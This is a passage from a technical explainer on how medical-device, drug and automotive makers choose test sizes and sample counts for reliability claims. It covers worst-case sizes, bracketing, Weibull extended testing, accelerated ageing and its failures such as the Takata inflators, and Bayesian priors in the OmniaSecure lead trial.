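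FDA recommends counting each stent as one specimen, however many repeating parts it has. A stent consists of many nearly identical struts, but they come from the same piece of metal and the same polishing run, so the effective sample size is much closer to the number of stents than to the number of struts. If a company counted each strut as a separate trial, one surviving stent with 59 struts would seem to support 95/95.

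Durability testing relies on engineering even more heavily. In the mid-2000s, makers of coronary stents typically ran fatigue tests on 8 to 12 stents. Testing 12 stents without a failure demonstrates only 78 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, so most of the evidence that the stents would last came from the calculated safety factor and the severity of the test. FDA did not set a sample size for durability tests but recommended that companies base it on their fatigue analysis.

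### When a middle size is worst

Testing only the extreme sizes works if performance gets steadily better or worse as size changes. FDA tells stent makers that the worst combination of size and conditions is occasionally in the middle of the range, and that they should check for this when they write the test protocol.

Balloons show how it can happen. ASTM gives the formula for the stress that pressure creates around the wall of a cylindrical balloon:

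stress = (P × D) / (2 × T)

Here P is the rated burst pressure, D is the diameter and T is the wall thickness. Large balloons usually have lower rated pressures, so the two terms on top pull in opposite directions. Suppose a company sells five diameters, all with walls 0.02 mm thick:

| Diameter | Rated pressure | Wall stress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 20 atmospheres | 152 MPa |
| 4 mm | 18 atmospheres | 182 MPa |
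| 5 mm | 16 atmospheres | 203 MPa |
| 6 mm | 12 atmospheres | 182 MPa |
| 7 mm | 10 atmospheres | 177 MPa |

If the strength of the balloon material averages 230 MPa with a standard deviation of 15, about 3 percent of 5 mm balloons would burst at their rated pressure, compared with about 0.02 percent of 7 mm balloons. A four-corner test with 59 balloons at each corner would use only 3 mm and 7 mm balloons and would pass about 97 percent of the time.

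The calculation takes a few minutes and would show the company that it should test the 5 mm balloon. ASTM adds the condition that the finished device must always fail in the balloon. If some devices leak at the bond between balloon and shaft, the wall stress may identify the wrong size. FDA's approach to burst testing would also catch the problem, because it calls for separate tests of balloons with different rated pressures.

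### Different tests, different sizes

A size that is worst for one requirement may be the best for another. FDA uses an example family of coronary stents with four diameters (2.5 to 4.0 mm) and four lengths (8 to 24 mm), or 16 sizes. Its recommendations for the stents and the balloons that deliver them include:

| Test | Sizes to test | Number of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility on X-rays | Smallest diameter, shortest length | 1 |
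| Balloon deflation time | Largest diameter, longest length, and others if needed | 1 or more |
| Repeated balloon inflation | Four corners | 4 |
| Loose particles and coating damage | Four corners and an intermediate size | 5 |
| Burst pressure, if all sizes have the same rating | Longest length of every diameter, and the shortest length of the smallest and largest diameters | 6 |
| Durability | The size with the worst fatigue life | Depends on the analysis |

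The reliability levels differ too. For repeated inflation, FDA recommends showing that 90 percent of balloons survive ten inflations, at 95 percent confidence. That takes 29 balloons without a failure, or 116 if a company makes the claim separately at each corner. For rated burst pressure, the level is 99.9 percent at the same confidence, which would take 2,995 balloons in a success-run test. Companies instead inflate each balloon until it bursts and calculate the rating from the measured pressures, much as injector makers do with activation force.

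Sizes are harder to rank for heating in an MRI scanner. A metal implant tends to heat most when its length is near half the wavelength of the scanner's radio waves inside the body, so both shorter and longer implants can heat less. Stronger scanners use shorter wavelengths, so the worst length is shorter. FDA therefore warns that the strongest scanner isn't necessarily the worst case, and recommends testing at both 1.5 and 3 tesla unless the company has compelling evidence that one of them is worse. If doctors are likely to overlap two stents, the company should consider their combined length.

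Companies also have to choose the worst conditions of use. For most coronary stents, FDA recommends durability testing in a mock artery with a 15 mm bend radius. It describes this as the worst case for 90 percent of the population, so about one patient in ten may have a tighter bend.

### Bracketing and matrixing in drug testing

Drug companies have a similar problem when testing shelf life, because they sell the same drug in several strengths and bottle sizes and have to store samples for years. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, described two ways to reduce this testing in its guideline Q1D. FDA issued the guideline in the United States as *Q1D Bracketing and Matrixing Designs for Stability Testing of New Drug Substances* (2003).

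Bracketing means testing only the extremes. In the guideline's example, a drug comes in three strengths and three bottle sizes, and the company makes three batches of each strength. Full testing would follow all 27 combinations over time, while bracketing follows only the 12 that pair the highest and lowest strengths with the largest and smallest bottles. If the extremes differ in stability, the sizes in between get a shelf life no longer than that of the less stable extreme.

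Q1D rules out bracketing if the company can't demonstrate that the selected strengths and bottles really are the extremes. It also generally rules it out when different strengths contain different inactive ingredients. And if both the bottle and the amount inside it vary, the company should not assume that the largest and smallest bottles are the extremes. Suppose tablets spoil when they absorb water, and a company sells three bottles:

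| Bottle | Tablets | Water entering per day | Water per tablet per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 0.3 mg | 0.010 mg |
| Medium | 50 | 0.9 mg | 0.018 mg |
| Large | 500 | 2.5 mg | 0.005 mg |

The medium bottle is the worst, and bracketing by bottle size would never test it. Under Q1D, companies should compare how much water or oxygen gets in per dose, along with features such as wall thickness and the amount of air in the bottle.

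Matrixing means testing a planned subset of the combinations at each time point and a different subset at the next. One of Q1D's examples has two strengths, three batches of each and eight time points over three years. Matrixing cuts the number of tests from 48 to 33. The company still tests every batch at the start, at 12 months and at the end, but skips about half of the tests in between. It assumes that the samples it tests at a given time point represent the ones it skips.

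This assumption is safest when the drug changes slowly and predictably. Q1D accepts matrixing if earlier data vary only a little, calls for a statistical justification if they vary moderately, and advises against it if they vary a lot. Leaving out whole combinations of strength and bottle is riskier than skipping time points, because the company may then have too little data to notice that two combinations age differently and may wrongly pool their data.

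Matrixing usually discourages a company from cutting too many measurements, because fewer measurements make the shelf-life estimate less precise, which generally means a shorter shelf life on the label. Worst-case testing of stents has no such penalty. A company with a weak justification for testing only one size can make the same 95/95 claim as a company with a strong one, unless a reviewer objects.

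ICH has replaced its separate stability guidelines with a single one. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports that the final text came out on 26 November 2026 and that regulators can begin implementing it. According to RAPS, the April 2025 draft had moved the material on bracketing and matrixing into an annex. That draft, which FDA also published, explicitly allowed worst-case testing for products already on sale. A company with several bottle types could test the one that lets in the most moisture. In the example above, the large bottle lets in the most water in total but the least per tablet, so the company would have to compare moisture per tablet to pick the right one.

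### When the assumed worst case is wrong

Documented cases of a company testing the wrong size are hard to find, perhaps because companies make these arguments in confidential applications. Regulators try to prevent the mistake. For example, FDA has a streamlined pathway for spinal plates, which surgeons screw to the spine to hold it still. A company using the pathway shows that its plate meets performance criteria set in advance. The tests use plates of a prescribed length, such as a neck plate spanning two levels of the spine, and FDA excludes a device from the pathway if the prescribed plate is not its worst case.

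Stent testing is a clearer example of a wrong assumption about the conditions of use. Manufacturers typically tested durability by pulsing stents outward and inward, as a heartbeat would, for the equivalent of ten years, or hundreds of millions of pulses. According to *FDA Recommendations for Nitinol Stent and Endovascular Graft Fatigue Characterization* (2007), these tests did not always predict how long the devices lasted in patients. Pelton, Schroeder and colleagues (2008) noted reports that up to 50 percent of some stents fractured within a year, and thought repeated movement inside the body was the likely cause. Arteries in the leg bend, twist and shorten as a person walks, so a stent that passed the pulsing test could still break at the knee.

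No choice of stent size would have fixed a test that left out bending. In its 2010 guidance, FDA listed bending, twisting, stretching, compression and crushing among the loads that companies should consider, depending on where the stent goes. The load can also change which size is worst. ASTM (2021) notes that engineers frequently use simulation to pick the worst stent size for fatigue testing, but its guide covers only uniform pressure around the stent. A company that followed the guide for a leg stent might correctly find the diameter most affected by pulsing, yet miss that the stents most likely to break are the long ones that cross a joint.

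## Long-life parts: fewer units tested longer or harder

Stent makers fit ten years of heartbeats into a shorter test by pulsing stents faster than a heart would. Makers of car parts also have limited time for testing. The soldered joints in an engine control unit, the electronics that run a car's engine, stretch and shrink each time the engine warms up and cools down, until they crack. If the unit has to last ten years at two starts a day, its design life is 7,300 of these cycles. At one cycle an hour, testing for one design life takes ten months, and a 95/95 claim requires 59 units to survive the test with no failures.

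Engineers can use fewer units if they test each one for longer than its design life, and they can shorten the test by making conditions harsher than normal use. Both methods depend on knowing how the part fails, which a test without failures can't reveal.

### Trading units for test time

Engineers often describe lifetimes with the Weibull distribution, in which the share of units still working at time t is

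R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^b)

η is the characteristic life, the time by which 63.2 percent of units have failed, and b is the shape parameter. If b is 1, a unit's risk of failing in the next hour is the same at any age. The risk rises with age if b is above 1, as it does when parts wear out, and falls with age if b is below 1, usually because units with manufacturing defects fail early.

If a share R of units survives one design life, this formula implies that a share R^(L^b) survives L design lives. All n units then survive with probability R^(n × L^b). Setting that equal to 1 − C gives the number of units needed:

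n = ln(1 − C) / (L^b × ln R)

For 95/95 at one design life, this is the familiar 58.4, which rounds up to 59. If the shape is 2 and the company tests for two design lives, it divides 58.4 by 2², or 4, and needs 15 units. Each unit that survives two lives counts as much as four units that survive one. Luko and Neubauer (2021), in *Building on Reliability*, tabulate the results for other cases, which round up to these numbers of units for 95/95:

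| Length of test | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 design life | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 1.5 design lives | 39 | 26 | 18 |
| 2 design lives | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| 3 design lives | 20 | 7 | 3 |

The smaller sample does not make the test easier to pass. If the shape is 2, a control unit that is 99 percent reliable over one design life has about a 55 percent chance of passing either the 59-unit test or the 15-unit one.

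The company could assume the wrong shape. If the true shape is 1, each unit that survives two lives counts as only two units, so 15 survivors count as 30 and demonstrate 90.5 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. A part that is only 95 percent reliable would then pass 21 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. If the true shape is 3, the same 15 survivors demonstrate 97.5 percent reliability at the same confidence.

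The cautious choice is therefore a low shape when units run for longer than one life, and a high shape when some run for less. CRGRAPH's *Life time tests* (2025), a guide from a German statistics software company, gives the example of a car part that must last 100,000 km. Ten parts have run the full distance, 20 have run 70,000 km and 40 have run 62,000 km, all without failing. With a shape of 2, the 70 parts count as about 35 that ran the full distance, which supports 95.5 percent reliability at 80 percent confidence. With a shape of 3, they count as only about 26, because failures are then more concentrated late in life and a partial run is weaker evidence.

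Longer testing also can't make up for a small sample if only some units are defective. Suppose 10 percent of control units have a badly soldered joint that cracks within the first year, and the rest last for decades. A sample of 15 will contain no defective units 21 percent of the time, however long the test, while a sample of 59 will contain none only 0.2 percent of the time. The Weibull formula with a shape of 2 does not describe this mixture, so testing 15 units for longer is not equivalent to testing 59.

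### Where the shape comes from

A company usually takes the shape from its records of similar parts or from published values for the same kind of failure. Luko and Neubauer say values above 1 and up to 4 are common for wear and fatigue. Electronics Cooling's *Modifying Sample Size* (2025) cites a study that found shapes of 3 to 6 for surface-mounted components from a production line under repeated heating and cooling. The range varies with the type of component and how consistently the factory builds it, so a value from one factory may be wrong for another.

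When the sample is small, small changes in the shape greatly affect the reliability a test demonstrates. An example in PCB007 Magazine supports 95/95 with seven units run for 500 cycles, using a historical shape of 4.29. The figures imply a required life of 300 cycles. If the true shape were 3, the seven units would demonstrate only about 91 percent reliability. PCB007 Magazine also warns that a shape estimated from few failures can badly misstate the sample size needed. As a rough guide, an estimate of 2 from ten failures is compatible with a true shape of about 1.3. At that shape, the 15 control units would demonstrate 92 percent.

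A company can best defend its choice of shape by using the lowest value that its failure records support and reporting how the claim changes with other values. If its records suggest a shape of 2 but can't rule out 1.5, it should test 21 control units for two lives instead of 15. Some published examples are less careful. In one guide, CRGRAPH claims 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence for a part that must last 300,000 cycles, after four specimens survive 600,000. The claim holds only if the shape is at least 2.45. With the shape of 2 that the guide uses elsewhere, it needs six specimens.

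Engineers also disagree about how much to lengthen a test to save units. CRGRAPH advises testing fewer units for longer. Electronics Cooling advises against extending a test by more than about 40 percent, because an error in the shape has more effect in a longer test and because the extra cycles may cause a kind of failure that would not otherwise occur. Under that limit, a 95/95 test with a shape of 2 needs about 30 units, twice as many as a two-life test. The limit seems right when the company has only a borrowed shape. A longer test is less risky for a company with many recorded failures of nearly the same part.

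A company must also decide in advance what it will do about a failure. In CRGRAPH's example, five parts can show 80 percent reliability at 80 percent confidence by running for 1.2 design lives with no failures, or 1.66 with one. Either plan is valid on its own. But if the company plans for 1.2 lives and extends the test only after a failure, a part that is exactly 80 percent reliable passes about 32 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. The company that tested more syringes after a failure lost statistical confidence in the same way.

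### Harsher conditions

Engineers shorten a test by raising a stress, such as temperature, load or voltage, and calculating how many times faster the part ages, which is called the acceleration factor. If the factor is 10, a month of testing counts as ten months of use.

For fatigue, engineers usually use a power law. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes the Coffin-Manson relation, in which the number of heating and cooling cycles a part survives falls as a power of the temperature swing. The paper cites exponents of about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastic that encases computer chips. If the control unit's temperature swings by 60°C in use and 180°C in the test, three times as much, then with an exponent of 2 each test cycle is equivalent to 3², or 9, cycles in use. The test then needs 811 cycles to cover the design life of 7,300, which takes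 34 days instead of ten months.

For chemical ageing, engineers use the Arrhenius relation, in which the reaction rate is proportional to exp(−E/(kT)). T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which sets how strongly the reaction responds to heat. Escobar and Meeker's example is an electronic part held together with adhesive, which runs at 50°C in use and 120°C in the test. Experience suggested an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 electronvolts. The acceleration factor is 13 at the low end and 46 at the high end. A company that assumed 46 would test for 79 days to represent ten years. If the true factor were 13, those days would represent less than three years.

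Any error in the acceleration factor is also raised to the power of the shape parameter. If the control units age 20 percent more slowly in the test than engineers assumed, and the shape parameter is 2, 59 survivors count as only 38, which shows 92 percent reliability instead of 95 percent. Escobar and Meeker repeat an earlier writer's view that factors of 10 are reasonable but that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination".

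Medical-device companies use a simpler rule for sterile packaging, the pouches and trays that keep a device free of germs until someone opens them. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Accelerated Aging of Sterile Barrier Systems and Medical Devices* (2021), known as F1980, assumes that ageing doubles in speed for every 10°C. Engineers call this multiplier Q10, and the acceleration factor is

Q10^((test temperature − storage temperature) / 10)

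With a Q10 of 2, packages that will sit on a shelf at 25°C age 2^2.5, or 5.66, times as fast in a test at 50°C. A shelf life of five years is 1,826 days, so the company ages the packages for 1,826 / 5.66 = 323 days and then checks that the seals still hold. If the true Q10 were 1.8, the 323 days would be equivalent to only 3.8 years on the shelf.

The guide allows for this uncertainty. It recommends staying at or below 60°C unless the company has shown that a hotter test is appropriate, because many plastics change in other ways above that temperature. It also requires the company to store packages at normal temperature for the full shelf life, in parallel, and treats the accelerated result as provisional until that study ends. Most success-run tests have no such check. ASTM's *Revision of F1980-21 Standard Guide for Accelerated Aging of Sterile Barrier Systems* (2025), a proposal to change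 the guide, calls the value of 2 a "scientific mistake", arguing that it comes from plastics tested well above the temperature at which they soften. It also argues that the rule makes tests needlessly conservative for packages kept at room temperature.

### The same failure, only faster

An accelerated test is valid only if the higher stress speeds up the failure that happens in use without causing a different one. This is hard to achieve, as the control unit shows. The 811 test cycles represent one design life for its solder. Its plastic casing, with an exponent of 5, ages 243 times as fast in the test as in use, so the same cycles represent 27 design lives. The casing might crack in the test even though it would never crack in a car. Corrosion from damp air might not speed up at all.

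Escobar and Meeker describe a test in which engineers aged light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two levels of electric current, and measured how they dimmed. Under the harshest conditions, 130°C and the higher current, the diodes began to fail in a different way. Including those results gave physically impossible lifetimes for normal use, so the engineers left them out. They might not have noticed the problem if the lifetimes had been wrong but plausible.

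A harsher test can also remove the cause of a failure, as happened with airbags made by the Japanese company Takata. An airbag's inflator is a steel canister of propellant that burns to fill the bag with gas. *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D*, written for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains why the canisters exploded. Moist air slowly leaked in past the seals, and years of daily warming and cooling made the damp propellant porous. In a crash, the propellant then burned too fast and burst the canister, throwing metal fragments at the people in the car.

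These inflators had passed the factory's acceptance tests and met the carmakers' specifications. The shortest time from manufacture to rupture was about seven and a half years. Blomquist notes that ageing the inflators with heat alone dried out the propellant. The standard cycling tests also kept it dry, because it lost moisture during the hot part of each cycle and took in only very dry air during the cold part. The tests were harsher than conditions in a Florida car in every respect except humidity, which the failure required. F1980 warns of the same problem with packaging and recommends controlling humidity so that hot air does not dry out materials that moisture would damage.

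The test left out years of exposure to damp heat, and more units would not have fixed that. Orbital ATK's *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016) covers inflators of one design returned from one car model in Florida. When fired, 45 of 544 from Miami-Dade County failed, compared with 3 of 192 from Duval County in the cooler north. If a manufacturer could have tested 59 inflators in the condition of the Miami-Dade ones, it would have had less than a 1 percent chance of seeing no failures, so 59 units would have been enough.

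Even after investigators understood the cause, Takata's successor, TK Global (2019), reported that it had found no accelerated test that equated directly to service life in cars. Its tests could show that inflators with a drying agent lasted better than those without one, but not how many years they would last. Orbital ATK had insisted on finding the cause before designing an ageing test, because a test designed without that knowledge might match a few known failures and still be wrong for other inflators. The recall was the largest in US history, according to Claims Journal (2024). BTW Media (2026) put it at about 67 million airbags in the United States and reported NHTSA's count of 28 deaths there.

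Some faults appear only in a narrow range of conditions. The trade magazine Electronic Design describes a stack of air valves that failed only under a certain level of vibration and at temperatures between −20 and −30°C, so they would have passed a test at −50°C.

### Breaking units to find weaknesses

In highly accelerated life testing (HALT), engineers raise temperature, vibration and other stresses until units break. They examine what broke, decide whether the same failure could happen in normal use, change the design if so, and continue. GlobalSpec's *The 10 key elements of successful highly accelerated life testing* describes the output as a list of ways the product fails, and says a HALT is unsuccessful only if it finds none. The method requires judgment about which failures matter. Escobar and Meeker cite a company that spent heavily to remove a weakness that would never have mattered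 outside the test chamber.

HALT doesn't give a reliability figure, because nobody knows how many hours of normal use an hour of testing represents. Engineers choose the stresses to break the product, often by several mechanisms at once, and each mechanism speeds up by a different amount. They also change the design in response to failures, so the units that broke no longer represent the product. Similarly, testers who attack a language model with hostile prompts learn what can go wrong, but not how often it will go wrong for ordinary users.

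In *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, Thomas criticizes the practice of putting a few units, often from before full production, through one extreme stress and claiming a "demonstrated" reliability if they survive. The extended-life formula shows how much such a claim depends on assumptions. Suppose three control units survive a test that engineers believe is equivalent to 20 design lives, and the shape parameter is 2. The three count as 1,200 units and appear to show 99.75 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. If the test is really equivalent to two design lives, they count as 12 units and show 78 percent.

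### What survivors don't reveal

Testing to failure at stresses closer to normal use does give reliability figures. Engineers run every unit until it fails and estimate the shape and characteristic life from the failure times. For example, if the estimates from ten control units are a shape of 2 and a characteristic life of five design lives, the estimated reliability at one design life is exp(−1/25), or 96.1 percent. With only ten units, the 95 percent lower bound is about 94 percent, even if the engineers are certain of the shape. As with the tolerance intervals for auto-injectors, the claim depends on the assumed distribution.

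The broken units also show which part failed and how much margin there was. Two suppliers might each send 59 control units that all survive 7,300 cycles, giving identical results, even if one supplier's solder starts cracking at 8,000 cycles and the other's at 30,000. A taxi that starts its engine ten times a day reaches 8,000 cycles in just over two years.

Electronics Cooling's *A Failure to Fail* (2025) explains why companies often stop a test before anything breaks. Designers hope for no failures so that they can use the part, and the people paying for the test rarely want to continue after it has passed, even though analysts need failures to estimate the part's life. The article describes a study of tin whiskers, tiny crystals that grow out of tin and can short-circuit a component. For one combination of component and solder, none of the 25 samples grew whiskers in 3,600 heating and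 cooling cycles. That result supports 92 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence for 3,600 cycles, but it does not show whether whiskers would appear after 5,000 cycles or never.

On an online forum for quality engineers, a user called DesignAssurance asked how to justify replacing a 59-unit test at 1,000 cycles with three to five units run to failure, if early tests showed no failures before about 5,000 cycles. Five units that all passed 5,000 cycles would demonstrate 97.6 percent reliability at 1,000 cycles with 95 percent confidence, assuming a Weibull shape parameter of 2, but only 88.7 percent assuming a shape parameter of 1. Five failure times would give only a crude estimate of the shape parameter, and the units might all come from one good batch.

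CRGRAPH recommends testing parts to the end of life early in development, when a company can still change the design. The company can then use the shape it measured to plan a success-run test on production units, provided they fail in the same way as the early ones.

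## Defibrillator leads: using prior information to test fewer units

A company that borrows a shape parameter from older parts is already relying on information from before the test. With Bayesian methods, it can also count earlier results directly toward the reliability claim, and so test fewer new units. One example is the defibrillator lead, a thin insulated wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart so that the device can detect dangerous rhythms and deliver the shock that stops them.

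### Counting earlier trials

The uniform prior, which cut the 59-unit test to 58, is the simplest beta distribution, with both parameters equal to 1. Statisticians often use beta distributions for pass/fail data because each success adds 1 to the first parameter, a, and each failure adds 1 to the second. As long as nothing has failed, the probability that reliability exceeds R is 1 − Rᵃ.

A 95/95 claim needs *a* to reach 59. Suppose a company has also tested 30 syringes of an earlier version without a failure. If it counts those trials in full, *a* starts at 31 and 28 new failure-free trials are enough. If it counts each old trial as half a new one, *a* starts at 16 and the company needs 43 new failure-free trials.

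| Old evidence | New clean trials needed | Chance that a 95% reliable syringe passes | Chance that a 99% reliable syringe passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 5% | 56% |
| 30 clean trials at half weight | 43 | 11% | 65% |
| 30 clean trials in full | 28 | 24% | 75% |
| 30 trials with one failure, in full | 62 | 4% | 54% |

The smaller tests pass more good syringes, but also more bad ones. If the new version is only 95 percent reliable, it has a 24 percent chance of passing 28 trials. A version that is 90 percent reliable would pass about 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for 59 trials. No prior can remove this risk, because limiting a 95 percent reliable syringe to a 5 percent chance of passing takes 59 units, whatever the company knew beforehand. A company that tests 28 is assuming that the new version is unlikely to be that bad.

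The number of new trials depends heavily on the old record. In the last row, with one failure in the 30 old trials, the company needs 62 new ones, more than if it had no old data. Leaving out that failure would cut the test by more than half. If the company had 58 old trials without a failure and counted them in full, they would support 95/95 before it tested any new syringes.

### Virtual patients

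Leads bend with every heartbeat and arm movement, and the metal conductors inside them can break. Medtronic withdrew its Sprint Fidelis lead in 2007 because the conductors fractured so often (Crossley, Sanders and colleagues, 2023, *Rationale and design of the Lead Evaluation for Defibrillation and Reliability study*). Fractures can take years to appear, but engineers can bend leads on a machine until they break.

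The Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a partnership between the FDA, companies and nonprofits, set up a working group in 2014 to find out whether such bench data could support a clinical trial. *Incorporation of stochastic engineering models as prior information* (Haddad, Himes and Thompson, 2017) describes the statistical method. The lead model randomly draws three values: how much bending the lead can withstand, how sharply it curves inside the body, and how active the patient is. From these it calculates when the lead would break. Each set of draws is a "virtual patient", and thousands of them give a prior for the share of leads that survive.

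A computer can generate any number of virtual patients, so they would outweigh the real ones if counted in full. The method therefore uses a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the virtual results to a power between 0 and 1. For pass/fail data, this is equivalent to counting fewer virtual patients, just as giving 30 old syringes half weight made them count as 15.

Once real results are available, a discount function sets the weight given to the virtual patients. If the virtual and real results agree closely, the virtual patients count for more, up to a maximum set in advance. If the results disagree, the number of virtual patients counted falls toward zero and the trial has to enroll more real ones. According to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, the comparison deliberately favors a model that predicts more failures than the trial finds over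 one that predicts fewer.

In 2015 and 2016 the working group sent the FDA a mock submission for a fictional lead, covering the general idea, the engineering model and the statistical methods in turn. *Mock Submissions to FDA/CDRH* (Myers, 2019), a talk by the FDA official who worked with the group, reports that a separate FDA team of doctors, engineers and statisticians reviewed it over several rounds and found it challenging. The exercise gave reviewers practice with the method, but it could not test the model's predictions because the lead did not exist.

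### A real lead

Medtronic, whose employee Tarek Haddad had chaired the working group, then used the method in a trial of a real lead. The new lead is about 1.6 mm thick, while leads then on the market were 2.3 to 2.9 mm. Crossley and colleagues planned to start with 500 patients and add more depending on the number of fractures. They simulated the trial for a good lead, with 99.9 percent unbroken after a year, and for a lead like the Fidelis, with 98.4 percent unbroken.

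| Fractures by the 500th implant | What happens next | Chance with a good lead | Chance with a Fidelis-like lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stop enrolling | 85.7% | 10.1% |
| 1 | Enroll 600 | 13.4% | 23.4% |
| 2 | Enroll 700 | 0.8% | 26.5% |
| 3 to 5 | Enroll 800 | 0.03% | 37.1% |
| 6 or more | Halt the study | 0% | 2.9% |

A second check came six months after the 500th implant. The good lead had a 94 percent chance of showing at most one fracture by then, compared with 1.4 percent for the Fidelis-like lead.

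The main safety test checked whether more than 90 percent of patients would avoid major lead-related complications for six months. In simulations, it wrongly passed a lead with a true complication-free rate of 90 percent less than 2.5 percent of the time, and it passed a good lead more than 90 percent of the time. This test used no virtual patients. Its prior was skeptical, with a median complication-free rate of 56 percent, so the lead could pass only if the data from real patients outweighed the prior.

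FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) gives the results that led FDA to approve the lead, under the name OmniaSecure, in April 2025. Of 657 patients, 19 had a major lead-related complication within six months. The Bayesian estimate of the complication-free rate was 96.7 percent, close to the 97.1 percent from a conventional analysis.

The virtual patients contributed only to a secondary estimate, the share of leads without a fracture. No real lead broke during an average follow-up of 12.7 months. The discount function gave the virtual patients the same weight as about 242 real ones, roughly half the planned maximum of 500. Because the model predicted slightly more fractures than the trial found, including the virtual patients lowered the bottom of the 95 percent interval at 12 months from 99.83 to 99.79 percent. The real patients alone easily met the 95 percent goal for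 this measure, so the approval did not depend on the virtual ones.

The analysis of real patients alone used a prior that the FDA summary calls non-informative, but that prior had a much larger effect. Even if all 657 patients had completed a full year, the zero-failure bound would support a fracture-free rate of only 99.44 percent at the matching one-sided confidence of 97.5 percent. Supporting 99.83 percent with this bound would take more than 2,000 patients without a fracture. The prior must have strongly favored very low fracture rates.

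### What the discount function cannot catch

A discount function protects against an optimistic prior only if the trial can show that the prior is too optimistic. A success-run test usually can't, because the company claims success only when nothing fails, and a run without failures is fully consistent with an optimistic prior. The 30 old syringes would therefore keep their full weight in every test that passed, and a 95 percent reliable syringe would still have a 24 percent chance of passing.

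Time causes a similar problem for leads. The trial was large enough to rule out a lead as fragile as the Fidelis, which would almost certainly have fractured in at least one of the 657 patients within a year. But a lead that starts to break in its fourth year would also produce no fractures in the first. Crossley and colleagues suggest that if the model and the trial agree, the model can be used to estimate fracture rates beyond the trial's follow-up. This is reasonable if engineers have checked the model against years of field data, as Medtronic did with the Fidelis and a more durable lead, but a year without fractures adds little to that evidence.

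The FDA accepted some long-term modeling. Its summary reports a projection that 98.2 percent of leads will be unbroken after ten years, with an interval of 96.4 to 99.7 percent. The summary also lists long-term performance as uncertain, and the FDA requires a study after approval that follows up to 2,000 patients for at least five years.

### Clinical trials and bench tests

The FDA already supported Bayesian trials of devices before the mock submission. Its *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) explains that devices suit the approach because they usually act physically and locally, so results from an earlier generation can predict those of a slightly modified one. In the guidance, the FDA accepts priors based on foreign trials, patient registries, pilot studies and data on very similar products.

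Companies should agree on the prior with the FDA before the trial and base it on unfavorable studies as well as favorable ones. The FDA may ask them to give the prior less weight if it outweighs the new trial. It may also allow a higher risk of approving a bad device when the prior evidence is good, but it decides this case by case and states no limit. The 28-syringe test would need such an allowance, since its risk of passing syringes that are only 95 percent reliable is nearly five times the usual 5 percent.

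In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance for drugs, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. Drug trials normally limit the chance of a false positive to 2.5 percent. The draft says this limit may not suit a trial that borrows earlier data, and that the FDA and a company can agree to judge the result by the probability that the drug works. The prior must then accurately summarize the evidence. The draft warns that a children's trial using adult results at full weight could meet its success criteria before any child was treated, a problem much like that of the 58 old syringes.

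The FDA has approved at least one product on this basis. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, which helps prevent repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, after a phase 3 trial whose main analysis formally included data from an earlier phase 2 trial.

Both guidance documents are about clinical trials. Practice is less settled for bench tests, such as firing syringes during design verification. US rules let a device maker choose its own statistical rationale, so a company could propose testing 28 units, but it would have to defend the prior without guidance written for that purpose. It would also gain less than it would in a clinical trial, where a smaller sample exposes fewer patients to an unproven device. At the $200 per unit that Eubanks assumed for auto-injectors, testing 28 units instead of 58 saves $6,000, which might not cover the cost of justifying the prior. The OmniaSecure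 trial took its prior from bench tests and its new data from patients.

### Assuming the least favorable prior

The usual objection to informative priors is that the company choosing the prior benefits from a favorable one. Requiring the company to include every old study only partly answers this objection, because the shape of the prior also matters. With a uniform prior and 30 trials without a failure, the resulting beta distribution puts the probability that the syringe is at least 95 percent reliable at 80 percent. Many other distributions give the same 80 percent but spread the probability differently above and below 95 percent reliability, and they lead to different sample sizes.

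Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing a single prior. The assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favorable result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) traces this line of work back to Bishop and colleagues in 2011. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that a complete prior usually adds assumptions nobody can justify, and that these matter most when a test produces few or no failures.

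Suppose a company is 80 percent sure that its syringe fails no more than 1 percent of the time, and says nothing else. The least favorable prior puts that 80 percent at a failure rate of exactly 1 percent, where a good syringe is hardest to tell from a bad one. It puts the other 20 percent just above 5 percent, where a bad syringe is most likely to pass. After n clean trials, the probability that the failure rate is at most 5 percent is at least

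0.8 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ)

This reaches 95 percent at 38 trials. The number depends heavily on the stated belief:

| Belief that the failure rate is at most 1% | Clean trials needed for 95/95 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 72 |
| 70% | 51 |
| 80% | 38 |
| 90% | 19 |

A company that is only 50 percent sure its leads' failure rate is low enough needs more trials than one that uses a uniform prior, even though the uniform prior gives just a 1 percent probability to failure rates that low. The difference comes entirely from the uniform prior's assumed shape.

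The same is true of the 28-trial test. If the company states only that it is 80 percent sure the syringe is at least 95 percent reliable, no number of failure-free trials can guarantee a probability above 80 percent that it is. The least favorable prior puts 80 percent of its weight at exactly 95 percent reliability and the other 20 percent just below it, and no test can tell those two apart.

The company still chooses the stated belief, but a reviewer can check it more easily than a whole distribution. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on history, such as the share of similar systems that met their goal after passing the same checks, then lowering it to allow for doubts about the records.

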